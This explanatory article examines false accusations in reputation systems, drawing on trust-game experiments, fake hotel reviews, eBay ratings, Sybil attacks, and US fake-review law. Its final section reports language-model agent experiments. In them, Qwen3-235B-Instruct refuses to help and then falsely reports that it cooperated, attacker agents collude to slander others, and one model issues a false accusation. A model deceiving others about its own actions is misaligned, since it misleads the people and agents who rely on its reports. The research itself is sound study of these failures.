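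False blame also occurs when nobody has money to gain from it. In an earlier experiment by Fonseca and Peters (*Will any gossip do?*, 2018), unfavourable lies made up 31% of messages about trustees who had returned a tenth or less of what they received, and still made up 10 to 15% of messages about other trustees. Of the investors who admitted lying, 53% said they had exaggerated to punish a bad trustee, and only 16% said they were trying to get ahead of other investors.

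#### When the liar shares someone's winnings

In *Nasty and Noble Notes*, observers did not slander cooperative players more often when it paid, which is somewhat reassuring. In the laboratory version, 126 students were observers for 24 rounds. In each round, they watched one player choose whether to cooperate and could then tell the next player what they had seen. If both players cooperated, each got €3. If only one cooperated, the defector got €6 and the cooperator got nothing. If both defected, neither got anything. Dores Cruz and colleagues varied whose winnings the observer shared.

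| Observer's winnings | False reports about cooperative players | False reports about uncooperative players |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| Same as the listener's | 10.9% | 16.0% |
| Same as the described player's | 17.1% | 59.4% |

False praise more than doubled when it earned the observer money, while false blame stayed at 11%. Dores Cruz and colleagues suggest that people dislike damaging someone who has behaved well. But the comparison is uneven, because successful false praise raised the observer's winnings by €6 and successful false blame by only €3. An observer who shared the listener's winnings also had little need to lie, because a listener who was told truthfully that the other player had cooperated could defect and win €6 for them both.

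The 17.1% in the last row is odd, since those observers lost money if the listener believed them. Some of their false blame therefore probably came from carelessness or spite, and the same may be true of the 11% in the other two rows.

### Why average trust survived

Peters and Fonseca expected that lying would make investors rely less on messages, that trustees would notice and return less, and that investors would then stop trusting them. Something like this happens in models where lying gossip ends cooperation, but in the experiment only the first step occurred. Without competition, the next investor sent 5.17 more tokens after a message that a trustee had returned half of the tokens than after a message that the trustee had returned none. With competition, the difference was 3.39 tokens when the message came from a team-mate and 1.71 when it came from a rival. Yet trustees returned 34%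 of what they received when investors competed and 37% when they didn't, a difference that could be chance, and competition had no detectable effect on how much investors sent.

One of the two reasons the researchers give is that trustees didn't notice that investors were relying less on messages. Their concern for their reputations and their expectation that investors would act on messages were about as strong as in the other groups. This isn't surprising, because nobody had told them that the investors were competing. The honey seller, by contrast, knows who its competitors are.

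The other reason is that exaggeration does little harm to cooperation, and may help it, because it still leads investors to send more tokens to good trustees and fewer to bad ones. Without competition, investors rewarded trustworthy behaviour more strongly after an exaggerated message than after a true one. This explanation works less well for rivals, because in the corrected analysis, competing investors who met a trustworthy trustee earned less after an exaggerated message than after a true one.

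The trustees' ignorance may have mattered a great deal, because honesty had probably stopped paying for some of them. Suppose a trustee with a bad report receives x tokens from the investor, and one with a good report receives x + Δ. After tripling, a trustee who always returns half keeps 1.5(x + Δ), and one who returns nothing keeps 3x. Returning half is more profitable only if

Δ > x

Investors sent an average of about 5.2 tokens per round over the whole experiment, including rounds in which they sent none. When the report comes from a rival, Δ is only 1.71, so a trustee with a bad report must still have received roughly 3.5 tokens, and cheating would have earned more. Without competition, Δ is 5.17, so a trustee with a bad report could have received almost nothing. This rough estimate assumes that investors sent the same average amount in every condition and rarely heard of returns above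 one half. If it is about right, trust held up partly because trustees kept returning tokens to maintain a good reputation even when it earned them less than it cost.

#### When everyone knows the reports are unreliable

In the 2018 experiment, Fonseca and Peters had 288 people play 15 rounds in one of four versions. Investors received no messages in the first version, accurate summaries from the computer in the second, and messages from other investors in the third. In the fourth, investors also received messages from each other, but with a 50% chance each round of getting a message meant for someone else. Trustees as well as investors knew about these mix-ups.

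About 20% of the investors' messages contained something false. Investors at first relied on these messages much less than on the computer's summaries, but relied on them more as the game went on. By the last five rounds, trust was as high as with accurate summaries and clearly higher than with no messages.

With the mix-ups, trust was lower from the sixth round on, and Fonseca and Peters could no longer distinguish it from trust in the version without messages. In their abstract, however, they report greater trust with highly inaccurate gossip than with none. Trustees returned less than when messages reached the right person, but more than when there were no messages.

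So gossip can support trust when a fifth of messages contain something false, but not when half of them may also be about the wrong person. The experiment doesn't show at what point between these levels gossip stops supporting trust. A 50% chance of a mix-up also doesn't mean that half of the reports are wrong, because a report about the wrong person can still be right by luck.

The mix-ups did benefit the less productive half of the trustees, who earned more when messages went astray than when they arrived correctly. Tokens sent to these trustees tripled, while tokens sent to the others grew sixfold. A seller of mediocre honey might likewise gain from a market full of unreliable reports, even without spreading any.

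### Whether listeners recognize slander

Fonseca and Peters (2021), in *Is It Costly to Deceive?*, tested whether listeners could recognize a false report before acting on it. In Exeter, 160 students played 24 rounds as investors against strategies that earlier participants had written down. The four highest earners in each group of eight won a £2 bonus, and 36% of the messages investors wrote to each other were lies. Investors rated how likely each message was to be accurate, from 0 to 100, before and after dealing with the trustee.

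Before the deal, participants rated false reports blaming trustworthy trustees as more accurate than true reports about them. The researchers attribute these ratings mainly to suspicion of reports that described behaviour far from the average. A similar test for surprise made listeners in the reputation simulation distrust the most honest agent.

After the deal, investors were better at telling true messages from false ones. They rated true messages about trustworthy trustees 21.6 points higher than false blame. They were better still at recognizing false praise of untrustworthy trustees, which they rated 34.1 points below true messages about them. If a rating above 50 counts as believing the message, investors were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

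Fonseca and Peters point out that false blame is harder to detect than false praise. Listeners find out whether a report was true by dealing with the trustee, which praise encourages and blame discourages.

#### What happens to the accuser

People might lie less if listeners punished them for it. After the last round, each investor could send up to 10 units to the person who wrote the latest message. The table shows the average amount sent.

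| Message | Trustworthy trustee | Untrustworthy trustee |
|---|---|---|
| True | 5.85 | 2.80 |
| Made the trustee look better | 4.00 | 4.36 |
| Made the trustee look worse | 3.46 | 5.00 |

Writers who falsely blamed a trustworthy trustee got 3.46 units, well below the 5.85 for those who told the truth about one. But writers who truthfully reported a cheat got only 2.80, so a truthful warning earned no more trust than a false accusation. The gap between 3.46 and 2.80 could easily be chance, and the figures of 4.00 and 5.00 are averages over only three and five messages. Investors sent more to writers whose messages they believed, and also to those who had said something nice.

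In a hypothetical version run online with 82 people, listeners punished liars more consistently. They punished false blame most, sending people who falsely blamed others 2.15 fewer tokens than they sent truthful writers. But truthful writers with bad news still got about one token less than those with good news. So an always-honest seller may lose some trust by warning buyers about a competitor's diluted honey.

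#### Seeing through the motive

Buyers may also consider an accuser's motive. Testori, Dores Cruz and Beersma (2024), in *Punishing or praising gossipers*, asked 1,651 people online to imagine investing up to $100 with each of two colleagues, Jackie and Casey. Most first heard Casey complain that Jackie missed deadlines, slacked off and was unprofessional with clients. Casey then either advised them to be careful with Jackie or boasted of being better at the job.

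Of the participants who heard the boast, 72% thought Casey was speaking out of self-interest, and 64% of those who heard the advice thought Casey meant to help. The researchers had added these unusually plain clues because people in a pilot study often misjudged the motives behind real workplace gossip. Participants who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were better at recognizing the helpful motive but no better at recognizing the selfish one.

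Recognizing Casey's self-interest reduced trust in Casey more than it protected trust in Jackie. Participants who thought Casey was being selfish trusted Casey less than those who had heard no gossip did. They also trusted Jackie much less, as did participants who thought Casey meant well. Among participants who judged the motive correctly, those who heard the boast invested only about $10 more in Jackie than those who heard the advice.

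This weakens one of the honey seller's few possible replies, which is to point out truthfully that its accuser also sells honey. Buyers may think worse of the accuser and still avoid the seller. That would not necessarily be a mistake, because a selfish person can make a true accusation, and nothing in the story showed that Casey's was false. Jackie's alleged faults were also closer to incompetence than to dishonesty, and participants had no money at stake.

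### Average trust and the harm to one target

Peters and Fonseca found no effect of competition on trust when they compared averages over all the investors in a group, but those averages could hold steady while one trustee lost nearly everything. Their data also show that trustworthy trustees earned significantly less in the round after false blame than in the round after a true report, whether or not the investors were competing. Untrustworthy trustees earned significantly more after false praise.

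The value of a good message gives a rough estimate of a trustee's loss from a false accusation. Suppose a trustee always returns half, but a message falsely states that they returned nothing. Without competition, the next investor sends 5.17 fewer tokens, so the trustee earns about 7.8 fewer. If the message comes from a rival of the reader, the trustee loses only about 2.6 tokens. For comparison, a trustee who returns half earns about 10.5 tokens from an investment of 7, which was typical when investors sent anything.

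Competition made lies more common, but readers discounted the reports. This protected trustees who were slandered but hurt those with good reports, which readers also trusted less. Readers could adjust this way only because they knew which team the writer was on, so they would not know to discount a report from a competitor posing as a disappointed customer.

Suppose one of the eight trustees in a group gets this false report in every round. Without competition, the slandered trustee loses most of their income, but the average investment across the group drops by only 5.17/8, or about 0.65 tokens, which a researcher might easily miss. In a honey market, the average might not fall at all, because a buyer who avoids one seller can spend the same money at another. Total sales would then look normal while the competitor took over the honest seller's customers.

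The experiments also prevented false accusations from persisting. Each message described only the trustee's latest round, and a new investor's message replaced it in the next round. On a marketplace, a competitor can post several false reports in an afternoon, and they may stay visible for years.

The other experiments provide less evidence of how much the target loses. In *Nasty and Noble Notes*, the odds that a listener cooperated were about four times as high after a good report as after a bad one, so false blame probably harmed its target. But even after a good report, only about half of the listeners cooperated. The 2018 experiment compares the average earnings of different types of trustee, which don't show how much a slandered trustee lost. The trustees in the 2021 experiment were recorded strategies with no reputation to rebuild.

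All of these games were brief and played for small stakes. Participants earned about 20 dollars on average in the Australian experiment and around £11 in Exeter. Small stakes may make people more willing to tell the truth, because they gain little by lying, but may also make lying feel harmless. Targets could not see the reports about them, so they could not deny them, and the accountant's case suggests that a denial can recover much of the lost trust.

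Also, unlike the honey seller's competitor, none of the accusers stood to take over the target's business. Players in the Budapest experiment came closer, because they competed with some of the people they described, and they spoke worse of those rivals. But participants in all of these studies acted alone. None could recruit others to repeat a story, write under several names, or choose one target and keep attacking it until its customers had left.

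## False negative ratings in online markets

A hotel can gain when travellers avoid the one next door, and some review sites let anyone with an e-mail address post a bad review. Fake reviews are hard to study because their writers try to make them look real. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, avoided this problem by comparing two websites instead of judging individual reviews, and they found signs that hotels post fake bad reviews of their neighbours.

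### Hotels and their neighbours

At the time of the study, anybody could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but the booking site Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. Faking a review on Expedia therefore meant paying for a room by credit card, which left a record.

A simple comparison of the two sites would prove little, because TripAdvisor's users might just be harder to please. Comparing hotels that have close neighbours with hotels that don't would have a similar problem, since the two groups may differ in quality. The researchers combined the comparisons. For each of 2,931 hotels they calculated

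(share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor) − (share of one- and two-star reviews on Expedia)

and asked whether this gap was wider for hotels with another hotel within half a kilometre. Fussy TripAdvisor users would widen the gap for both groups, and dirty rooms would draw complaints on both sites. Fake reviews by neighbours would widen it only for hotels that have neighbours.

The gap was 1.9 percentage points wider for those hotels, where the average share of bad reviews on TripAdvisor was 25%. The gap also depended on who owned the neighbour. Mayzlin and colleagues expected companies with many hotels to post fewer fake reviews, because getting caught at one hotel would damage the reputation of all the others. Their estimates imply the following differences from a hotel with no neighbour.

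| Neighbouring hotel | Extra share of bad reviews on TripAdvisor |
|---|---|
| Chain hotel, owner has many hotels | 0.4 points |
| Chain hotel, owner has one hotel | 3.0 points |
| Independent hotel, owner has one hotel | 4.7 points |

For a typical hotel with 120 reviews, 4.7 points comes to about six extra bad reviews. (The evidence that independent hotels are worse neighbours than chain hotels is the weakest part, and only just better than chance.)

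The main alternative explanation, that users of the two sites have different tastes, is hard to reconcile with the table. TripAdvisor's users would have to dislike a hotel more when the chain hotel next door is run by a small owner than when it is run by a large company, and guests can hardly ever tell which it is. A hotel's own type of owner made no significant difference to its bad reviews, and its neighbours made no significant difference to its five-star reviews, as you would expect if hotels attack their neighbours and praise only themselves. Independent hotels did have more five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, but its users may just like independent hotels, so Mayzlin and colleagues consider their evidence for slander stronger than their evidence for fake praise.

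Some of their checks gave weaker results. When they counted only one-star reviews, the effect of having any neighbour could have been due to chance, though the effects of the neighbour's type remained. Some effects were smaller when they replaced Expedia with another booking site, Orbitz. Hotels with neighbours also didn't have a larger share of reviews from accounts that had posted only one review, which are the easiest to fake. Careful fakers may have avoided using such accounts, or TripAdvisor may have removed reviews posted from them.

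The study can't show that any particular review is fake. If a hotel had six fake bad reviews on top of the usual 30, a traveller who dismissed any one of the 36 as a competitor's work would be wrong five times out of six. The study also can't count fakes that are equally common at all kinds of hotel, and it has no data on lost bookings. A fake review may also be accurate by accident, for example if a competitor invents a complaint about dirty rooms and the rooms are dirty. The figures are for TripAdvisor before 2014 and may be a poor guide to review sites now.

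### An honest firm among firms that fake

In an appendix, Mayzlin and colleagues model two firms that can each fake praise for themselves and complaints about the other. Let p be the price, t how strongly buyers prefer one product over the other for reasons besides quality, and γ how quickly the cost of faking complaints rises, including the damage to the firm if somebody catches it. A little more slander wins the attacker sales worth p/(2t). It costs γ times the amount of slander e that the firm is already producing. The firm therefore stops where the two are equal:

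e = p / (2γt)

Doubling the cost γ halves the slander but never ends it. Slander is also heaviest where t is small, as it is for two jars of honey that buyers can't tell apart. (With books the motive may disappear, because two books on the same subject can help to sell each other.)

Buyers in the model know how much faking to expect and correct for it exactly. If both firms fake, nobody is misled and the effort is wasted. But an honest firm does badly. Suppose buyers expect every honey seller to raise its own rating by 0.3 stars and lower its rival's by 0.2, but only one of two equally good sellers fakes.

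| | Honest seller | Rival that fakes |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Rating on the site | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Buyers' corrected estimate | 4.2 | 4.7 |

To correct the ratings, buyers subtract 0.3 for fake praise and add 0.2 for slander. This wrongly lowers the honest seller's rating by 0.3, because it never praised itself, and raises its equally good rival's by 0.2, because nobody slandered the rival. The honest seller ends up half a star behind, even though the buyers aren't naive. As Mayzlin and colleagues put it, a consumer who expects fake reviews "will think that the firm is terrible" if it posts none. The seller could avoid this if buyers knew it was honest, but that is what it is trying to establish.

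### Sales after the first negative rating

The hotel study has no sales figures, but a study of eBay does. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, compiled the histories of eBay sellers and found that when a seller received its first negative rating, its sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week. If each rate held for four weeks, a seller starting at 100 jars a week would end up selling 72 a week instead of 122, or about 41% fewer.

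Later negative ratings on eBay did much less damage than the first. This doesn't fit well with the Beta counting model, in which a seller with 40 honest acts would fall from 97.6% to 95.3% after one bad report and to 93.2% after two, so the second does almost as much damage as the first. It looks more like buyers pay extra for a spotless record, and a single bad rating ends that premium. If so, one false rating from a competitor might do most of the harm that a campaign would do to a seller with no other negative ratings.

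These data rarely separate deserved ratings from undeserved ones, though. A seller who starts shipping late will get a complaint, but will also lose repeat customers who never read it. The drop in sales therefore reflects both the rating and whatever caused it. A false rating has no such cause, so its effect could be much smaller than the eBay figures. But a new customer sees the same red mark whether or not the rating is deserved.

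Cabral and Hortacsu also found that further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first. The seller may have stopped trying once its record was no longer perfect, buyers who saw one complaint may have become more willing to add their own, or one enemy may have left several ratings. Only the last two explanations could apply to an always-honest seller, but outsiders would probably suspect the first.

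Sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave eBay, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than usual. The cynical explanation is that sellers who plan to quit cheat their last customers because they no longer need a good reputation. But an honest seller whom a competitor drove out with false ratings would leave the same record, and anyone who studied it later would mistake the seller for a cheat.

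### Why it is easier to lower a rival's score

Good sellers have ratings close to the maximum, so fake ratings can lower their scores much more than raise them. Suppose two honey sellers each have 100 ratings averaging 4.8 stars. If one gives itself ten fake five-star ratings, its average rises to 4.82. If it instead gives its rival ten fake one-star ratings, the rival's average falls to 4.45, and the rival then needs 190 new five-star ratings to get back to 4.8. Fake negative ratings have this advantage mainly against good sellers, since ten fake ratings in either direction move a three-star average over 100 ratings by the same 0.18.

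A more sophisticated system can give more weight to ratings from users who themselves have good reputations. Simone, Škorić and Zannone (2012), in *Flow-based reputation*, studied a system of this kind, in which the reputation of user x is

r_x = (1 − α)s_x + α Σ_y (r_y / ℓ) A_xy

Here s_x is the site operator's estimate of x before seeing any ratings. A_xy is y's rating of x, from 0 (very bad) to 1 (very good), with 0.5 if the two have never dealt with each other. The sum of all reputations is ℓ, so r_y/ℓ is y's share of the total and determines how much y's rating counts. The number α sets the weight of users' ratings relative to the operator's estimate. Because reputations appear on both sides of the equation, a computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the reputations barely change.

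Users in this system cannot rate themselves, so an attacker can raise its own score only indirectly, by rating up the users who favor it and rating down those who don't, so that the favorable opinions count for more. It can harm a rival directly by rating that rival zero. In the simulations, slander had roughly ten times the effect of self-promotion. The difference may be partly due to group size, since the slander runs had 100 users and the self-promotion runs had 200, and one rating counts for more in a smaller group. But the researchers also split the slander attack into its direct and indirect parts, and the direct part was about ten times as strong as the indirect part.

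With 100 users of equal reputation and α at 0.9, a user who changes its rating of the honey seller from 0.9 to 0 lowers the seller's score by only 0.9 × 0.9 / 100, or about 0.008. The harm is proportional to the attacker's own reputation, so a competitor can do the most harm by building a good reputation before attacking. It can also give bad ratings to the seller's satisfied customers, which makes their praise count for less.

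An operator can stop slander completely by ignoring negative ratings. An older system called EigenTrust in effect does this by adding up one user's ratings of another and replacing any negative total with zero. In an example from Simone and colleagues, a man with 900 negative ratings and no positive ones gets the same score as he would with 200 of each. EigenTrust would keep a competitor from ruining the honey seller, but buyers couldn't tell a notorious cheat from a seller with a mixed record.

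### One false complaint per customer

In the pizza market of *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, the service can spot a false complaint and from then on refund that client without making an effort. This limits a malicious client to one false complaint, provided the service believes that every client is self-interested, committed to the truth, or malicious. A self-interested client won't complain about a good pizza because she would pay a small fine, and a client committed to the truth won't lie. Only a malicious client, who values the harm more than the fine, would complain falsely, so her first false complaint identifies her as malicious.

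The reputation system doesn't accept complaints about refunded orders, so she then has nothing more to gain and leaves. (An always-honest service can use this defence, since it truthfully admits that the order failed.)

The limit of one complaint holds only if clients come back under the same names and honest clients never complain by mistake. If some honest clients do, a malicious client can pretend to be careless and go on complaining until serving her is no longer profitable. The service will give up on her sooner if it thinks honest clients hardly ever misreport. Jurca and Faltings therefore suggest clearer feedback forms, or asking for feedback only when something went wrong, because fewer honest mistakes make it harder for malicious clients to pass as careless.

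They also argue that malicious clients gain nothing by working together so long as ten complaints harm the service no more than ten times as much as one. This assumption is reasonable if each complaint carries a fixed penalty. It fits eBay less well, where the first bad rating did the most damage, and it wouldn't hold on a site that suspends sellers after a certain number of complaints. A competitor can also pay ordinary clients to make one false complaint each.

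A competitor's ability to complain under new names undermines the result most. In the pizza example, the service earns 0.19 on an average order and loses 2.5 from a complaint, so each false complaint wipes out the profit on about 13 orders. A competitor with 50 names can wipe out the profit on 658 orders. The competitor keeps the pizzas and pays at most 50.50, for 50 pizzas and 50 fines of 0.01.

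Jurca and Faltings say their method doesn't suit most online retail, where customers rarely return to the same seller. It suits a barber, or a delivery firm with regular business clients. Ratings from the honey seller's regular customers could be trusted, but a competitor is unlikely to pose as one.

### Filters and false identities

Many rating systems try to remove suspicious ratings before they calculate a score. A simple filter drops any rating far from the rest. Suppose the honey seller has 20 honest ratings, all four or five stars and mostly five, and the filter ignores ratings more than two stars from the median (the middle rating when they are sorted). Three false one-star ratings then have no effect, because the median stays at five and the filter drops all three.

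With 21 false ratings, the median is one star, so the filter drops all the honest ratings as outliers and the seller's score is one. The filter works very well until the false ratings outnumber the honest ones. For a new seller with four honest ratings, that takes five false ones.

An attacker with fewer accounts can use three-star ratings, which pass this filter. Ten of them would lower an average of 4.8 over 100 ratings to 4.64, nearly half the drop that ten one-star ratings would cause without a filter. Hotel owners seem to have faced a similar tactic, since Mayzlin and colleagues mention complaints to TripAdvisor about fake *two*-star reviews from competitors.

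These filters also drop true warnings. If another seller begins to dilute its honey this month, the first buyers to notice will be outliers. Genuine reviews are also often extreme, because people are more likely to write one after a very good or very bad experience. The listeners in the reputation simulation made the same mistake when they took the most honest agent's surprising statements for lies.

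Another option is to look for signs of faking in the text. Mayzlin and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Ott and others, who hired people to write fake hotel reviews and found that real reviews were more specific about the layout of rooms and buildings. But the hired writers had never seen the hotels, while a competitor across the street has. Fakers can also easily add the details a program checks for once they learn what those are.

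#### Many accounts, one attacker

A filter can also ignore raters with poor reputations or give their ratings less weight, as the flow-based system does. Attackers usually get around this with a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many users who vouch for each other. Simone and colleagues began with 200 real users and added fake accounts that gave the target the worst rating and each other the best. The fake accounts also gave low ratings to users who had praised the target.

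When there were as many fake accounts as real users, the target kept about 40% of its reputation. Each new fake account did the most harm while the fakes numbered less than about 60% of the real users. After that, the attacker needed more and more accounts for the same effect. Attacking one honey seller could take 200 accounts in this system because every user counts in the target's score, even those who have never dealt with it and count as neutral. On a site that averages only the ratings a seller has actually received, 20 fake accounts would count as much as 20 real customers.

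The best protection in these simulations was a smaller α, which gives more weight to what the operator knew beforehand. If α is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the attacker cannot affect half of the honey seller's score. However, a smaller α also makes the operator's own mistakes last longer, including any good opinion it once had of a cheat. A larger group of users whom the operator trusts from the start also helps, but it is useless against slander if an attacker gets into the group.

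If a site requires a purchase, as Expedia did, anyone posting false reviews must buy a room or a jar of honey for each false identity. The requirement also discourages real customers from posting reviews, and Mayzlin and colleagues note that Expedia had far fewer reviews than TripAdvisor. With fewer honest ratings, each false one that gets through moves the average more. Orbitz and Amazon accepted reviews from buyers and non-buyers and marked which reviewers had bought the product, but a site that does this must still decide how much the unmarked reviews should count in the average. TripAdvisor let hotels contest suspicious reviews, so somebody had to judge each contested case, as a verifier would.

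### The law on fake reviews

Regulators used to deal with fake reviews under general rules on advertising. In 2009 the cosmetic surgery company Lifestyle Lift agreed to pay $300,000 to settle claims in New York that it had faked reviews of itself. In 2012 the UK's advertising regulator told TripAdvisor to stop promising "honest, real, or trusted" reviews, because TripAdvisor couldn't assure consumers that all of them were genuine.

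In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces the Consumer Review Rule, which took effect on 21 October 2024, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses. The rule bans creating, buying or spreading reviews by people who never used the product, and reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience. A competitor who invents a complaint about syrup seems to break it as clearly as a seller who invents praise. The rule also forbids paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative, as Mondaq's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* explains, so a competitor can't legally hire customers to complain either. At the end of 2025, the maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation. If each fake review counts as one violation, the six extra bad reviews in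 the hotel study could cost their writer over $318,000.

Enforcement has been slow. On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent ten unnamed companies warning letters, which KJK calls the agency's first coordinated public warning about the rule. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), reported that the FTC had by then alleged a violation in only one case, against Growth Cave. That case was mainly about false earnings claims, with some allegations about testimonials. DLA Piper also describes an FTC order finding that an AI company was not responsible for such reviews, despite an earlier settlement with the agency.

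Two more cases came after the letters. The FTC settled with TruHeight, which sells supplements that are supposed to make children and teenagers taller. Then on 11 May 2026 the Department of Justice and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, and Minnesota brought a similar suit. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, the complaint alleges that the company posed as a series of local repair firms but employed no technicians, and that the defendants, their employees and their relatives wrote five-star reviews of these firms and bought more.

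The Growth Cave and Premium Home Service allegations are about praise that a company arranged for itself. Slander is probably harder to prosecute, because somebody has to find out who wrote it before they can sue. When a company has suspiciously good reviews, investigators can start with that company, but a false complaint about the honey seller could have come from any of its competitors or from a customer whose honey had crystallised.

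The size of the fine matters less than the chance of paying it. If a false complaint brings a competitor $50 in extra profit, the maximum fine makes the complaint unprofitable on average only when the chance of having to pay is above about one in 1,060. There have been so few cases so far that a careful competitor may well think its own chance is lower. In the model of Mayzlin and colleagues, a higher expected penalty would still reduce slander, because it raises γ. But large companies stand to lose more than small ones from the publicity of a lawsuit, so the rule may have its greatest effect on large companies, whose neighbours already had the fewest extra bad reviews.

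## Accusations among language-model agents

When a buyer has an AI agent shop for them, the agent may judge the honey seller by what other agents have written. Those agents run on language models, so they can invent a complaint, repeat it and argue for it fluently. The evidence on how such agents handle false accusations comes from a controlled game and a few incidents on live platforms, and the game's results are more reassuring.

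### A donation game with public gossip

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built ALIGN, a system in which language-model agents play the donation game, with cost c and benefit b as before. Partners never meet twice. After each round the recipient posts a message about the donor that every agent can read, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers told each agent to care only about its own long-run payoff.

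Agents alternate between giving and receiving. Suppose everyone helps recipients with a clean record and refuses any agent that a message has ever reported for refusing. A donor that always helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c again in the one after, and so on. With a discount factor δ this is worth

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c) / (1 − δ²)

A donor that refuses keeps c but never gets help again, so its future payoff is zero. Helping is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least c/b. In the experiments c was 1 and b was 5, so the threshold was 0.2, and the researchers usually set δ to 0.99.

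All this assumes that recipients tell the truth. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium, meaning no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If messages describe helpers and refusers in the same way, helping can't improve a donor's record, and the donor loses c. Messages that always stated the opposite of the truth would do less harm, since readers could learn to reverse them. Even truthful messages don't rule out universal refusal, because if every other donor ignores them, an agent that starts helping loses c and gets nothing back.

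In the proof by Zhu and colleagues, honest reporting survives because a recipient's message doesn't affect its own payoff, so the recipient gains nothing by lying. It also gains nothing by telling the truth, and the same indifference let reporting drift in the simulations by Számadó and colleagues. A recipient that profited from harm to the donor would have a reason to lie.

The formula can be extended to show what false reports would cost. If recipients wrongly report a share q of helpful donors as having refused, a clean record is worth

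((1 − q)δb − c) / (1 − (1 − q)δ²)

The value of a good name is about 198 with no false reports and about 54 with 5% false reports, a loss of almost three quarters. An agent still gains by helping, but the real loss could be larger because, as under the scoring norm, an agent that refuses a slandered partner is recorded as having refused, and others then refuse it too.

Zhu and colleagues argue that free text helps here because it can carry context that a bare label can't. When agents could send only an approving or disapproving signal with an agreed meaning, cooperation fell for four of the eight models tested and stayed above 90% for the other four.

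### Results by model

The table shows how often donors helped at δ = 0.99. The last two columns come from a version in which donors could also post their own account of what they had done, true or false.

| Model | Helped, no gossip | Helped, with gossip | Helped, with self-reports | Truthful self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 94% | 97% |
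| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Gossip raised cooperation for every model, and some models responded to the discount factor (δ) much as the theory predicts. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never helped when δ was 0.1, helped 80% of the time at 0.5 and always helped at 0.99. GPT-4o Mini helped every time even at 0.1, where helping is a losing strategy, so its cooperation is weak evidence of whether reputation works.

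Zhu and colleagues conclude that cooperation survives deceptive self-reports for most models, but it collapsed for three of the eight. In one example, Qwen3-235B-Instruct reasoned that the recipient would report its refusal truthfully, but that other agents might not know which of the two conflicting reports to accept. It therefore refused and wrote that it had cooperated. Because a bare denial can leave readers in doubt even when it is false, refusing can look less risky to a liar. Each figure is an average of only five runs, and some vary widely between runs. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

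#### Two agents that collude

A harder test added two attackers that always refused to help, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers.

The rules of the game probably explain much of this. In the standard version, nine agents play 36 rounds, so each pair meets once and each agent is a donor about four times. Only the recipient can report on a donor. If the attack used these numbers, an honest agent would on average receive one false accusation and three truthful reports. An attacker would refuse about four recipients, at most one of them its accomplice, so at least three would have reason to complain. No attacker could accuse the same agent twice or open a second account.

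Zhu and colleagues also say that agents can check gossip against their own experience. Because pairs never meet twice, a donor has never dealt with its current recipient, but it may have dealt with the accuser. If an agent helped an attacker and then reads the attacker's claim that it refused, it learns that this attacker lies. A shopper's agent that had never dealt with the honey seller or its competitor would have no such experience to check against.

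This test measured the payoff gap between the ordinary agents and the attackers, which doesn't show what happened to any single target. Suppose six ordinary agents earn 10 each, a seventh, honest agent loses 4 because everyone trusts its accusers, and the attackers earn 2 each. The ordinary agents average 8, so the gap is still a large 6 despite the honest agent's loss. The experiments on people's gossip had the same weakness when they compared averages over whole groups.

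False accusations also appeared without any attackers. In one game, a donor called Jack helped, but the recipient, running on Qwen3-235B-Instruct, posted that Jack had "chose[n] to defect" and advised other agents to refuse him until he reformed. Nobody had instructed it to lie, and it gained nothing from the false report. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made the opposite error, praising a refusal as cooperation. These may well be mistakes rather than slander in the strict sense, but Jack's record would look the same either way.

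#### A market where cautious buyers hurt honest sellers

Zhu and colleagues also ran a market with six sellers and six buyers, which is closer to the honey seller's situation. A seller chooses high or low quality. A buyer chooses an expensive customised product, a cheap standardised one, or nothing, and then posts a review. The seller's profit depends on both choices.

| Seller's quality | Buyer orders customised | Buyer orders standardised |
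|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 0 |
| Low | 3 | 1 |

Customised goods are worth buying only from a seller the buyer trusts. Sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner chose high quality 99% of the time with reviews and 11% without them. Their average profit rose from 1.06 per round without reviews to 1.91 with them.

Sellers running on Kimi-K2-Instruct also chose high quality 99% of the time, but only 38% of purchase decisions were for customised goods. Their average profit was 0.76, less than the 1.05 they had made without reviews, when most of them sold low quality.

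This follows from the payoffs in the table. If a share t of buyers trust a high-quality seller enough to order customised goods, that seller earns an average of 2t per buyer. A low-quality seller that nobody trusts still earns 1 from every buyer who orders standardised goods. An honest high-quality seller therefore earns more than an openly low-quality one only if more than half of the buyers trust it. Slander that cut the trusting share from 60% to 40% would make the low-quality seller the higher earner, even if every buyer kept buying. The experiment didn't include slander of this kind, since only buyers could write reviews and each reviewed the seller it had just dealt with.

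### A story planted by an impostor

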